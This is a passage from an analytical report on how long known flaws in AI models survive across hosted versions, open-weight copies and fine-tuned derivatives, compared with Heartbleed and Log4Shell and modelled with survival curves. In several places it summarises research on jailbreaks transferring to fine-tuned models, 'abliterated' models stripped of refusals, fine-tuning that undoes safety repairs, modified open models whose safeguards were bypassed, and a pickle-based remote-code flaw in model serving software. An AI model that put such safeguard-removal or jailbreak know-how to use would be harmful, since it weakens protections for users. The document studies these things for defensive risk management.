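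Users can put pressure on a provider to keep a model. OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back because some subscribers said they needed more time, and retired it there on 13 February 2026. The August 2024 snapshot for developers was to stay available for another eleven months. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, considered GPT-4o fundamentally unsafe because it was prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions, and he saw the campaign to save it as a symptom of the same problem. People who like a model's flaw will not welcome a fix, a difficulty that hardly arose with Heartbleed.

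Whether to shut off a flawed model immediately or leave it up for a while depends on how harmful the flaw is and what the product does. If a model gives dangerous drug doses, a hospital is better off with an error message. If it has become slightly too flattering, cutting off thousands of products would do more harm than leaving it up for a few months. The provider often can't tell what each product does, because it may see only an account name and its requests.

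Only about 8% of the migrations in Kim's data went to a different provider, and the share was about the same whether or not the developer reported a breakage. The provider therefore loses little business when it retires a model, so fear of losing customers needn't count for much in this decision. Its customers bear most of the disruption.

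## Model hubs and server scans: how long downloaded copies stay in use

Unlike a hosted model, an open-weight model has no shutdown date, so people can keep running a downloaded copy for as long as they want.

Many of these files spread through Hugging Face, a website where people publish models much as Java developers publish libraries on Maven Central. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there. A company might publish a model on the site in January, learn in June that it recommends dangerous drug doses, and publish a repaired version in July. By then, other people could have uploaded identical copies (mirrors), compressed the original to run on a laptop, fine-tuned it for medical questions and built products on these versions.

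| Copy in use | Who has to act | Would the fix arrive unasked? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that fetches the newest files from the original page | The developer, by replacing the files on that page | Yes |
| The same program, if the repaired model has a new page | The program's owner, by changing the model's name | No |
| Mirror | Whoever uploaded it, then its users | No |
| Compressed version | Whoever compressed it, by repeating the work, then its users | No |
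| Fine-tuned version | Its maker, by training again, then its users | No |
| Product with the file on its own servers | The product's owner | No |

A program that fetches the newest files by name gets a repair automatically, much like a customer using an alias. Everyone else has to learn about the repair and install it.

### New versions on new pages

Developers on Hugging Face often put a new version of a model in its own repository, with a separate page and name, instead of updating the old one. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice in a study of 52,227 language models. A program that loads the model by its old name keeps getting the old version.

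Users can't learn much from a model's name either. Hugging Face has no official version numbering system, and only 6.64% of models carried explicit version information. Where developers did use numbers, the researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of change in major and minor versions. When a Java library goes from 2.4 to 2.5, a developer can reasonably hope for a small, compatible change. Model users can't infer that from the number, so they have to test a new version to find out whether it is a repair or a different model.

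Some developers replace the files on a model's existing page. Anyone who then downloads the newest files gets the new weights, often without knowing it. Ajibode and colleagues found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. They detected the changes by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file's contents change. Some of the changes may not have affected the model's answers.

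A silent replacement could fix a flaw for people who never asked for a repair, but it could equally introduce a new one. It also makes a survival curve harder to measure, because two companies that name the same model may be running different weights. A hash would show which file each company has, but it wouldn't identify compressed or fine-tuned versions, whose hashes differ even if the flaw remains.

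A fix can also be delayed before it reaches Hugging Face. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the finished weights on Hugging Face, and they have to update the two sites by hand. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models. On average, changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after 15.82 days. But in the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, often with little happening on one site while work continued on the other.

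One Indonesian language model had no updates on Hugging Face between 23 June and 22 September 2020, although its developer made several on GitHub in July and August. When updates on Hugging Face resumed, they included only a few of the GitHub changes.

The 16-day average probably understates the delay, because it leaves out changes that were never carried over. It also covers all kinds of changes, many of them to documentation or code, and the researchers matched activity by timing instead of following individual fixes. A flaw in the weights involves a further delay, because correcting the training script doesn't change the model until someone retrains it.

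### Families of derivatives

Laufer and colleagues found 147 models, spread over five generations, in the family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, five by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants.

The other 128 models must therefore descend from those two. If IBM repaired the original, the makers of the two fine-tuned models would decide whether the repair could pass through their models to the other 128. Log4j's direct dependents similarly controlled whether its fix reached the packages that relied on them. The makers of the 128 models could instead start again from IBM's repaired model, but they would lose whatever the models in between had added.

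These are only the derivatives whose makers declared a parent. For their versioning study, Ajibode and colleagues started with 196,211 language models and dropped 143,184 (73%) because they couldn't identify what the models were based on, though some of these were original models or sat behind an access form. They traced the rest to 299 bases. They took most of these from a configuration field that gives a model's type, such as Llama, so the 299 are closer to broad families than to exact sets of weights. For many models, even a diligent owner would therefore struggle to find out whether a flaw in a particular original model affected their copy.

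Warnings may not reach users of derivative models either. Laufer and colleagues compared model cards, the pages that describe what a model does and where it falls short. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its derivative's, and around 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggested that software had written them. The licence also changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually to looser terms and sometimes in apparent conflict with the original licence. A developer who wrote a duty to update into the licence could not count on everyone passing it on.

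### Old models still get downloaded

Hugging Face's download records should show whether people abandon old models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that a disproportionate number were of models from before 2023.

Longpre and colleagues don't think this reflects real use, and blame outdated automatic software that keeps loading models without doing anything meaningful with them. For example, the automated tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, regularly fetched a small model called OPT-125M that few people used. They therefore based much of their analysis on downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This makes sense for measuring popularity, but it can't show how long models stay in use, because it excludes every download of a model more than a year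 old, including those by people who still depend on it.

Download counts can also entirely miss old models that are still in use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that a company that downloads a model once and then runs it on its own machines may count as a single download, however large the deployment. Cloud services that keep their own copies cause the same problem. Log4j download counts likewise missed programs that nobody rebuilt. *The ATOM Report* also finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other available usage data, which supports using them to compare how popular models are, but not to estimate how long a given company keeps its copy.

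### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its withdrawal

In October 2022, the American AI company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that makes pictures from text. It removed the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024.

Other people re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 after it was removed. Longpre and colleagues ranked the most downloaded models among those created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025. A page called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second, with 2.4% of the downloads, behind DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known releases of 2025. Another, "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive", came fifth, with 1.1%. The model dates from 2022, so both pages must be later uploads.

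The percentages cover only pages less than a year old, so the two copies had a smaller share of all downloads, and some of their downloads may have come from automated software. The one-year filter also wrongly counted weights from 2022 as a new model, because a re-upload gets a new creation date.

Whatever Runway's reason, the withdrawal is a fair test of how far a developer can recall a released model. A program that fetched the model from Runway's page would have lost its source, somewhat as it would if a provider shut down a hosted model. But its owner could have got it working again by switching to the name of a re-upload, which had exactly the same weights and any flaws in them. Hugging Face could also have removed the re-uploads, which would have slowed new downloads but not affected the copies already on people's machines.

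### How long models stay in projects

Program code is better evidence than downloads because it shows when developers stop naming a model. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 310 open-source Python projects from the first release in which each used an open model. They compared every release with the next, 2,814 pairs in all, and did the same for the projects' ordinary software libraries. Some projects maintain several versions side by side, so they split the 310 projects into 451 release lines, each a single sequence of releases.

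| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Release lines that ever removed one | 8.2% | 35.5% |
| Release lines that ever replaced one with another | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Median growth in number, among lines that grew | 2.0 times | 1.29 times |

Developers mostly add models and leave the old ones in place. At least 87% of release lines never removed or replaced a model. The gap between models and libraries in the first row is partly an artefact, because nearly 39% of the library changes were updates to a newer version of the same library, and models have no comparable version numbers to track. The gap in removals is less likely to be an artefact.

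The counts also give a rough estimate of how long models stay in use. Developers removed a model in 47 pairs of releases and replaced one in 25, so they dropped a model in at most 72 of the 2,814 pairs, or 2.6%. If every model faced that chance at each release, half would be gone after about 27 releases, or more than two years at one release a month. Models probably last longer than that, because many projects use several models and drop only one, and because the researchers also counted a removal when a developer deleted just one of several places where the code loads a model.

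On the other hand, a model named in the code doesn't necessarily serve users, and a flaw in a model that runs only in tests can't hurt a customer. The most frequently added model was bert-base-uncased, a version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, and projects often load small models like this only to test their own software. Of the 328 changes for which developers gave a reason, 107 involved testing or evaluation.

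The choice of projects probably pushes the estimate the other way. Banyongrakkul and colleagues included only projects that had published a release since January 2025. This leaves out projects abandoned before then, whose models stay in use for as long as anyone runs the software.

Flaws seem to be a minor reason for changing models. Developers attributed 120 of the 328 explained changes to new features and only four to inconsistent or poor output, the category closest to a flaw in the weights. One developer switched models to avoid a licence agreement and a compulsory account. These figures can't show how developers would react to a serious public warning, and there may have been none for these models. Developers also documented only 17% of removals, so some of the rest may have been responses to flaws.

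A survival curve showing how long models stay in a project's code would be more useful than any of this evidence. Koohjani and Costa (2025), in *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models*, planned to produce one with the Kaplan–Meier method, using 30 months of changes in roughly 800 popular projects. They do not appear to have published results. Their curve would also need careful interpretation here, because they planned to count a switch from Llama 3 to a compressed Llama 3 as an update, even though the compressed version may have the same flaws.

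### The flaw that spread between model servers

A self-hosted model needs serving software, which loads the weights, accepts requests and returns answers. A flaw in this software can be patched like any other bug, so the Heartbleed and Log4Shell data apply to it far more directly than to a flaw in the weights.

*ShadowMQ*, a report by the security software vendor Oligo Security, describes such a flaw in several of the most widely used serving programs. These programs often run on many machines and pass messages between them using a library called ZeroMQ. Several used a function that unpacked each incoming message with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle data can contain instructions that run when it is unpacked. The programs did not check who sent the messages, so an attacker who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

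Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code elsewhere. Some of that code had been copied. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another serving program, began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025), which covered Oligo's report that November, traces the root cause to Meta's code. Oligo's evidence of copying is clearer for vLLM, SGLang and Modular than for Meta, whose programmers may have used the same unsafe function independently.

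Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024. Fixes for vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM followed in May 2025, and Modular's fix came in June. When Oligo published its report, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete, and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve had no fix.

Seven or eight months passed between Meta's patch and the later ones. For shared code in Windows programs, Nappa and colleagues found a gap of at most 118 days. Copied code is harder to trace than a transitive dependency such as Log4j. A program that depends on a library names it somewhere, so a tool can follow the chain of dependencies. Once a programmer pastes the code into another project, that link is gone, and someone has to read the code and recognise the same mistake.

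These dates record when maintainers released patches. Oligo gives no figures for how long users then took to install them. It searched the internet for the distinctive bytes with which ZeroMQ opens a connection, and found thousands of exposed connections, some clearly belonging to working AI servers. The search doesn't show how many were vulnerable, because many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ and the opening bytes don't indicate which version of vLLM or SGLang, if any, is running. The Heartbleed scanners, by contrast, could tell a vulnerable server from a patched one.

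When a company decides what to fix, it has to distinguish flaws in the software from flaws in the model's weights. Installing a new version of vLLM doesn't change the weights, so a model that gives wrong drug doses will keep giving them, and replacing the weights doesn't fix the pickle bug. The software patch should normally be easier, since the model's answers ought to stay much the same, but it can still cause problems. Banyongrakkul and colleagues mention a project that dropped an older image model after performance problems with a new version of Transformers, the library that loaded it. A company that likes its old model therefore has some reason to delay updating the software around it.

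### What owners can do without the developer

One advantage of self-hosting is that the owner of a downloaded copy can change its weights on the day the flaw becomes known, without anyone's permission. They can retrain the model on corrected examples, though this may not remove the flaw. They can also keep the old file and go back to it if the repair makes things worse.

Few owners may have the skill or equipment to do the work, but not every owner has to do it. Three groups that repackage models for easier use (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in Longpre and colleagues' data. If these groups promptly replaced their versions of a flawed model, a large share of new users would get the repaired one. But they can't change the copies people already run, whereas hosting companies patched many Heartbleed-affected machines at once.

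People may also stop using old models even if nobody repairs them. Longpre and colleagues point out that AI develops so quickly that a better or cheaper model usually appears within a year. This gives owners a reason to switch that users of an old logging library never had. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families of derivatives grew quickly and then more slowly, along S-shaped curves, so people seem to lose interest in building on a model as it ages.

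Developers can lose interest in an old model without removing it, and the projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed mostly added new models alongside the old ones. Replacement is probably faster for a chatbot's main model, whose quality users notice, than for a small model that has sorted documents well enough in the background for years.

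## Model tests: whether a flaw is inherited and whether a fix can be adopted

Every program that included an old log4j-core contained the same flawed code, and installing a patched version removed it. Using such cases to predict what will happen with AI models assumes that products built on a flawed model share its flaw and that their owners can easily adopt a fix. Tests on models only partly support each assumption.

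In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term "foundation model", Bommasani and colleagues warned that a foundation model's defects pass to every model adapted from it. Whether they were right matters because so many models share the same few ancestors. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models on Hugging Face, about 90%, back to 161 models.

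### What survives fine-tuning

Some weaknesses survive fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) took jailbreaks that worked on several open models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on fine-tuned versions of the model they came from than on those of unrelated models.

The original models have many weaknesses that derivatives could inherit. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tried to get eight open-weight models to break their own safety rules. On average, single requests succeeded 13% of the time and conversations of several turns 64%. The rate for conversations ranged from 26% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 93% for Mistral Large 2. The exact figures are uncertain because an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both conducted the conversations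 and judged the answers, and because Cisco sells protection against such attacks. The test covered only the developers' own releases, so it does not show whether derivatives inherit the weaknesses.

Safeguards seem to carry over less reliably. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 15 benchmarks. Their group of eight averaged 4.9 points below the original on a score for resisting harmful requests. But one of the eight, which scored 17.5 points lower, is the version of Llama from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, not a derivative. The other seven lost 3.1 points on average, ranging from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 6.2. A smaller group of Qwen models showed no average loss in safety.

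One of the Llama derivatives is "abliterated", meaning its maker tried to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Its safety score fell by only 1.9 points. Either the removal didn't work well or the score doesn't measure part of what people mean by safety.

Several research groups have compared medical models with their parents, which is relevant to the example of dangerous drug doses. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, gave the general model Qwen3-8B a score of 5.60 and a medical model made from it 4.50. For a larger pair, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its parent on all six safety measures, including fairness between demographic groups. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models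 for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

Bommasani and colleagues were probably right that defects can pass from a model to its derivatives, but a derivative can also lose a safeguard its parent had or pick up a new problem from its own training. These studies measure broad scores, and none of them follows one particular error, such as a wrong dose for one drug, from a parent model through its derivatives. A close comparison with Log4Shell would need that kind of study.

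Fine-tuning may also undo a repair. *SPQR* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning as an unintentional attack, because training on harmless data can bring back behaviour that a developer had trained out. A program that contains a patched log4j-core has the fix, but a developer who rebuilds a medical model by fine-tuning a repaired parent has to test whether the repair is still there afterwards.

The same doubt applies to compression and merging. Han and Takahashi cite research that found safety training to be brittle under pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. In a merged model, a flaw from one parent could persist, weaken or disappear. An owner who knew the model's ancestry would know which flaws to test for, but would still have to run the tests to find out whether the model has them.

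### The size of the change

The Heartbleed patch added one check, and any C programmer could read it and see what it did. Retraining a model can change most of its weights. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards, has roughly a billion weights, and nobody can compare the old and new ones and work out how the model's answers will differ.

A developer can change far fewer weights, but even a small change to the weights can alter behaviour substantially. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a library of tools for repairing fine-tuned models, cites research suggesting that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated from those affecting skill. A repair aimed only at safety might therefore damage something else.

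### What else changes

OpenSSL's patch added a check that discarded only requests legitimate programs had no reason to send, so an administrator could install the patch without expecting anything else to break.

Customers who switch AI models have much more to worry about. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) on 900 questions that tested specialist knowledge, hard mathematics and following instructions exactly. They asked each model every question 50 times because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

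They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to attribute to chance. To check this rule, they shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times, applied the rule each time, and found no false positives.

| Switch | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
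|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even where the average rose, the newer model did reliably worse on 4 to 8% of the questions. A product that depends on one of those questions would get worse after an upgrade that looked like an improvement.

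Some of the losses matter only to certain products. Almost all of the drop in Sol's instruction-following score disappeared when the scoring ignored surface details of format. A person reading the answer might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

These shares are probably too high for routine work. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks where the models often answered the same question correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, and rejected several popular benchmarks that had too few such questions. Answers are less likely to change on a task the model always gets right, such as sorting simple emails. The three models are also successive products rather than repaired copies of one another, and a developer fixing a single flaw might change less of the model's other behavior. But when a provider offers the fix only in its next model, customers who want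 it have to accept all the other changes too.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe such a switch in a working product. Their employer, Verint, runs a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff. Its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to retire. Eleven candidates passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost, and then:

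- Two OpenAI models dropped out because they couldn't reliably produce the XML format that the product needs.
- Three more dropped out because the team couldn't be confident that they answered better than the old model. One of these, Amazon's Nova Micro, gave about 9 percentage points fewer correct answers on the company's own questions.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered well but too slowly.

That left five, most of which had gaps in regional coverage. The company chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Nova 2 Lite for work that involved processing files. The team estimated that both gave more correct answers than the old model, but the company's test set had only about 50 questions, and the team's statistical method allowed for an error of several points either way. The team also had to do a good deal of checking to find out which models were safe to adopt, whereas organizations patching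 Heartbleed did not have to choose among eleven candidates.

Most developers probably check much less. In the code changes that Kim collected, only 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works. About 11% of the changes added at least one line of testing. Some developers may have run tests and not mentioned them, but many seem to have changed the model's name without testing the new model.

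### Showing that the flaw is gone

Where a Heartbleed scan gave a yes or a no, a test for a flaw in a model usually has to estimate a rate.

Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers about a drug. Its chance of giving 300 safe answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees 300 safe answers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. A product that answers 100,000 such questions a month could still give hundreds of dangerous answers. The result also applies only to questions like the ones in the test, and users may word theirs differently or ask in another language.

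Asking each question only once is an especially unreliable way to detect changes between model versions. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller open-weight models in which this method missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the questions on which the model's behavior hadn't changed.

The choice of test can reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a Llama model with a version fine-tuned on school mathematics. The fine-tuned version gave far fewer harmful answers than the original on one benchmark and more on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results also varied surprisingly when they made trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model. Two companies could therefore test the same repair in good faith and disagree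 about whether it worked.

### A name for the flaw

The CVE Program gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160, so a scanner, a Linux distributor and an administrator can all use that number to refer to the same bug. The system has gaps even for software. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, a Red Hat speaker described how inconsistent names make it hard to match a flawed component to the products that contain it.

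Most flaws in a model's behaviour get no CVE number. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to security flaws in its products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It also generally assigns no numbers to problems on its own servers. A hosted OpenAI model that recommended dangerous doses would fall outside the policy for both reasons. OpenAI asks people to report safety problems through other channels, but those reports don't give other companies a common name for the problems.

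NVIDIA argues that an individual model should not usually get a CVE number, because the vulnerabilities lie in the software that loads and uses the weights. People inside the CVE programme seem to lean the same way. According to the October minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group on AI stressed that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. The group was drafting guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a number, so the programme had not ruled them out. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* takes nearly the opposite view, that existing catalogues leave out attacks on models and that someone needs to close the gap.

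NVIDIA's argument works well for bugs in serving software, but it leaves a flaw such as wrong drug doses without a number.

Catalogues do exist for types of AI weakness. MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, also keeps a list of general kinds of software weakness, and its *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contains four entries, including one for prompt injection. Such an entry describes a type of flaw, like "missing length check", rather than a particular flaw like Heartbleed. Chang and colleagues likewise used one code from each of two other catalogues to label the jailbreaks in all eight of their models, although the models differed enormously in how often they failed. An owner can't use a label like that to tell whether a particular flaw affects their copy, or whether the latest version fixes it.

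*No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, argues that the lack of shared identifiers delays fixes after flaws are discovered. This is plausible, because researchers may describe the same flaw differently.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who report them in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system would matter most for an inherited flaw, because someone who finds it in one product may not know which other products derive from the same model. The private warnings about Heartbleed likewise missed several companies that needed them.

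### Flaws that do have a narrow fix

Users can sometimes patch a model's behaviour, as Verint's team did in a small case. Qwen3-32B also had trouble with the XML format at first, but the problem went away when the team added correctly formatted examples to the prompt. The change was a few lines long, and a program can check whether a file is valid XML. The team could also test whether the longer prompt had made the answers worse.

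Han and Takahashi built something closer to a patch for the weights. While a model processes a request, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Run the original, well-behaved model on harmful and harmless requests and record its internal state.
2. Subtract the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The difference is a direction associated with caution.
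3. Package that direction as an adapter, a small file of weight changes that strengthens it.
4. Load the same adapter into different derivatives of the original model.

The adapter needs no retraining, and owners can remove it if they don't like the result. It raised the safety score of the Llama group by about 8.5 points on average, with little change in general knowledge or in how often the models refused harmless requests. One adapter worked on many derivatives, so it is an exception to the rule that each derivative's maker has to repeat a repair.

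The average gain was larger than the average loss, so the adapter made the models more cautious than the original instead of restoring the old behaviour. In the Qwen group, gains in safety came with greater losses in other areas. Most of the tests used very small models, and Han and Takahashi don't claim that the adapter can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. The adapter also adjusts a general tendency to refuse, so it doesn't help when a model gives a wrong dose by mistake.

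Owners of open weights can also undo such a repair. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could get past the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested by modifying the models. This matters to someone worried about deliberate misuse, but much less to a hospital that wants the repair to work.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to fix. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers have found it difficult to remove what a model has learned. They can filter the training data instead, which has worked fairly well for whole areas of science but less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If a model has already learned the material, filtering means training a new one.

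### Which flaws resemble software bugs

Besides bugs in serving software, AI products can have other flaws outside the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists model files that run malicious code when loaded, as well as tampered adapters and tokenizers (which split text into pieces). The packages that a model's code depends on can also be flawed. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that when a package had a reported flaw, a median of 87.5% of its versions were affected, so a developer who had pinned an older version probably still had the flaw.

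| Flaw | Do derivatives have it? | Likely fix | Fit with the software record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in serving software or another package | Only if they run on the same software | Software patch | Close |
| Unsafe model file | Some do | Save the weights in a safer format | Fairly close |
| Wrong output format in one product | Depends on that product's prompt | Change the prompt | Partial, because each product needs its own fix |
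| Weak refusals | Often, to a varying degree | Adapter, filter or retraining | Partial |
| False facts or poor judgement | Probably, unless fine-tuning changes them | Retraining or a different model | Poor |
| Dangerous knowledge | Probably | New model trained on filtered data | Very poor |
| Openness to prompt injection | Probably | Filters and limits on what the model can do | Very poor, because no patch removes it |

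The patch curves for Heartbleed and Log4Shell can serve as a direct proxy only for the first row of the table and, with some care, as a proxy for the second. For lower rows, producing an adequate fix could take longer than adopting it.

Unsafe model files also closely fit the software precedents, which is not reassuring. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had publicly flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. One of them, a popular model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had 24 fine-tuned descendants, some of which had kept its unsafe file format. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models named in more than 5,000 public code repositories. Some of those projects may be abandoned, and a flag doesn't prove that a file contains anything malicious.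 But among the recurring patterns in the code that used these models, they found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

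## Calculation: how long a known model flaw might survive

Nobody has followed a known flaw in a foundation model through all the products that use it. A rough estimate can still be made by giving each way of deploying the model its own survival curve, then averaging the curves, weighted by the number of products each describes. The curve for downloaded copies is the hardest to choose because they have no shutdown date. Log4Shell is a reasonable stand-in, since its fix also had to reach users one at a time.

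### Fitting a curve to Log4Shell

*Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* gives two points on the Log4Shell curve, 65% of libraries still affected after three months and 50% after 308 days. Someone who knew only the half-life might assume that the share keeps halving every 308 days:

S(t) = 2^(−t/308).

This gives 82% at day 90, which is 17 points too high, and only 4% after four years. It misses the early wave of patching and most of the long tail.

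A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the time until a machine part fails, lets the rate of fixing change. Its formula is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. With k = 1 it is an ordinary exponential. With k below 1, the rate of fixing falls as time passes.

Two measurements are enough to find the two unknowns. Taking logarithms gives (t/λ)^k = −ln S(t), which is 0.431 at day 90 and 0.693 at day 308. Dividing the second value by the first removes λ:

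(308/90)^k = 0.693/0.431 = 1.609, so k = ln 1.609 / ln 3.422 ≈ 0.387.

Putting k back into either equation gives λ ≈ 795 days, so the curve is

S(t) = exp(−(t/795)^0.387).

In this calculation, about 48% of libraries are still affected after one year and 28% after four. A month after disclosure, developers are fixing about 0.36% of the remaining affected libraries each day, and after a year the daily rate falls to 0.08%.

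Google's count from December 2021 is a rough check on the curves for the first days. After ten days, 25% of affected packages had a fixed version, compared with 17% under the Weibull curve and 2% under the exponential.

There is no such check on the later years, and two points cannot establish the curve's tail, because other curves also pass through them. Developers may have fixed 28% of the libraries within three months, while the number still unfixed halves every 576 days. Or 51% of the libraries may have had developers who were going to fix them, with a half-life of 54 days, and nobody will ever fix the other 49%.

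| Curve | Day 90 | Day 308 | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half-life 308 days | 82% | 50% | 44% | 4% |
| Weibull | 65% | 50% | 48% | 28% |
| 28% fixed early, the rest halving every 576 days | 65% | 50% | 47% | 12% |
| 51% fixed with a half-life of 54 days, the rest never | 65% | 50% | 50% | 49% |

The three curves that fit both measurements give nearly the same figure after one year, but range from 12% to 49% after four. The Weibull curve is a convenient middle case, and its four-year figure is a guess.

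### Adding up the ways of deploying a model

Let w_i be the share of affected products that use the model in way i, and S_i(t) the survival curve for those products. The curve for all products together is

S(t) = sum of w_i × S_i(t),

with weights that add up to 1. No published data show how products divide between the ways of deploying a model, so the weights here are illustrative.

| How products use the model | Illustrative weight | Assumed curve |
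|---|---|---|
| Through an alias | 50% | The provider moves all of them to a repaired version within days |
| Through a pinned snapshot | 30% | All of them stay until the shutdown on day 180 |
| As a downloaded copy | 20% | Weibull curve from Log4Shell |

The example assumes that the developer both hosts the model and publishes its weights. It also assumes that, on the day the flaw becomes public, a repaired version exists and the developer announces that it will shut down the flawed one in roughly six months, the notice period OpenAI promises for most models.

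At day 90, the sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.43, so 43% of products still have the flaw.

| Time since disclosure | From pinned snapshots | From downloaded copies | All products still affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| 90 days | 30% | 13% | 43% |
| 200 days | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| One year | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Four years | 0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The half-life of this mixture is only a few days, because alias users alone make up half of it. Within a week, a provider could truthfully announce that half of all affected products no longer had the flaw, but that share would then hardly change for almost six months.

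Adding up the days each product keeps the flaw gives a different result from counting flawed products on one date. Out of 100 products, the 30 with pinned snapshots contribute 30 × 180 = 5,400 product-days. The 20 downloaded copies contribute about 4,300 in the first year and 12,200 over four years. That four-year figure is about two thirds of the total exposure, from a fifth of the products.

### Changing the assumptions

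Each row below changes one part of the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 200 | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 43% | 11% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Shutdown on day 14 | 15% | 13% | 11% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Shutdown on day 60 | 45% | 13% | 11% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Shutdown on day 504 | 45% | 43% | 41% | 40% | 5.6% |
| 20% alias, 60% pinned, 20% copies | 75% | 73% | 11% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
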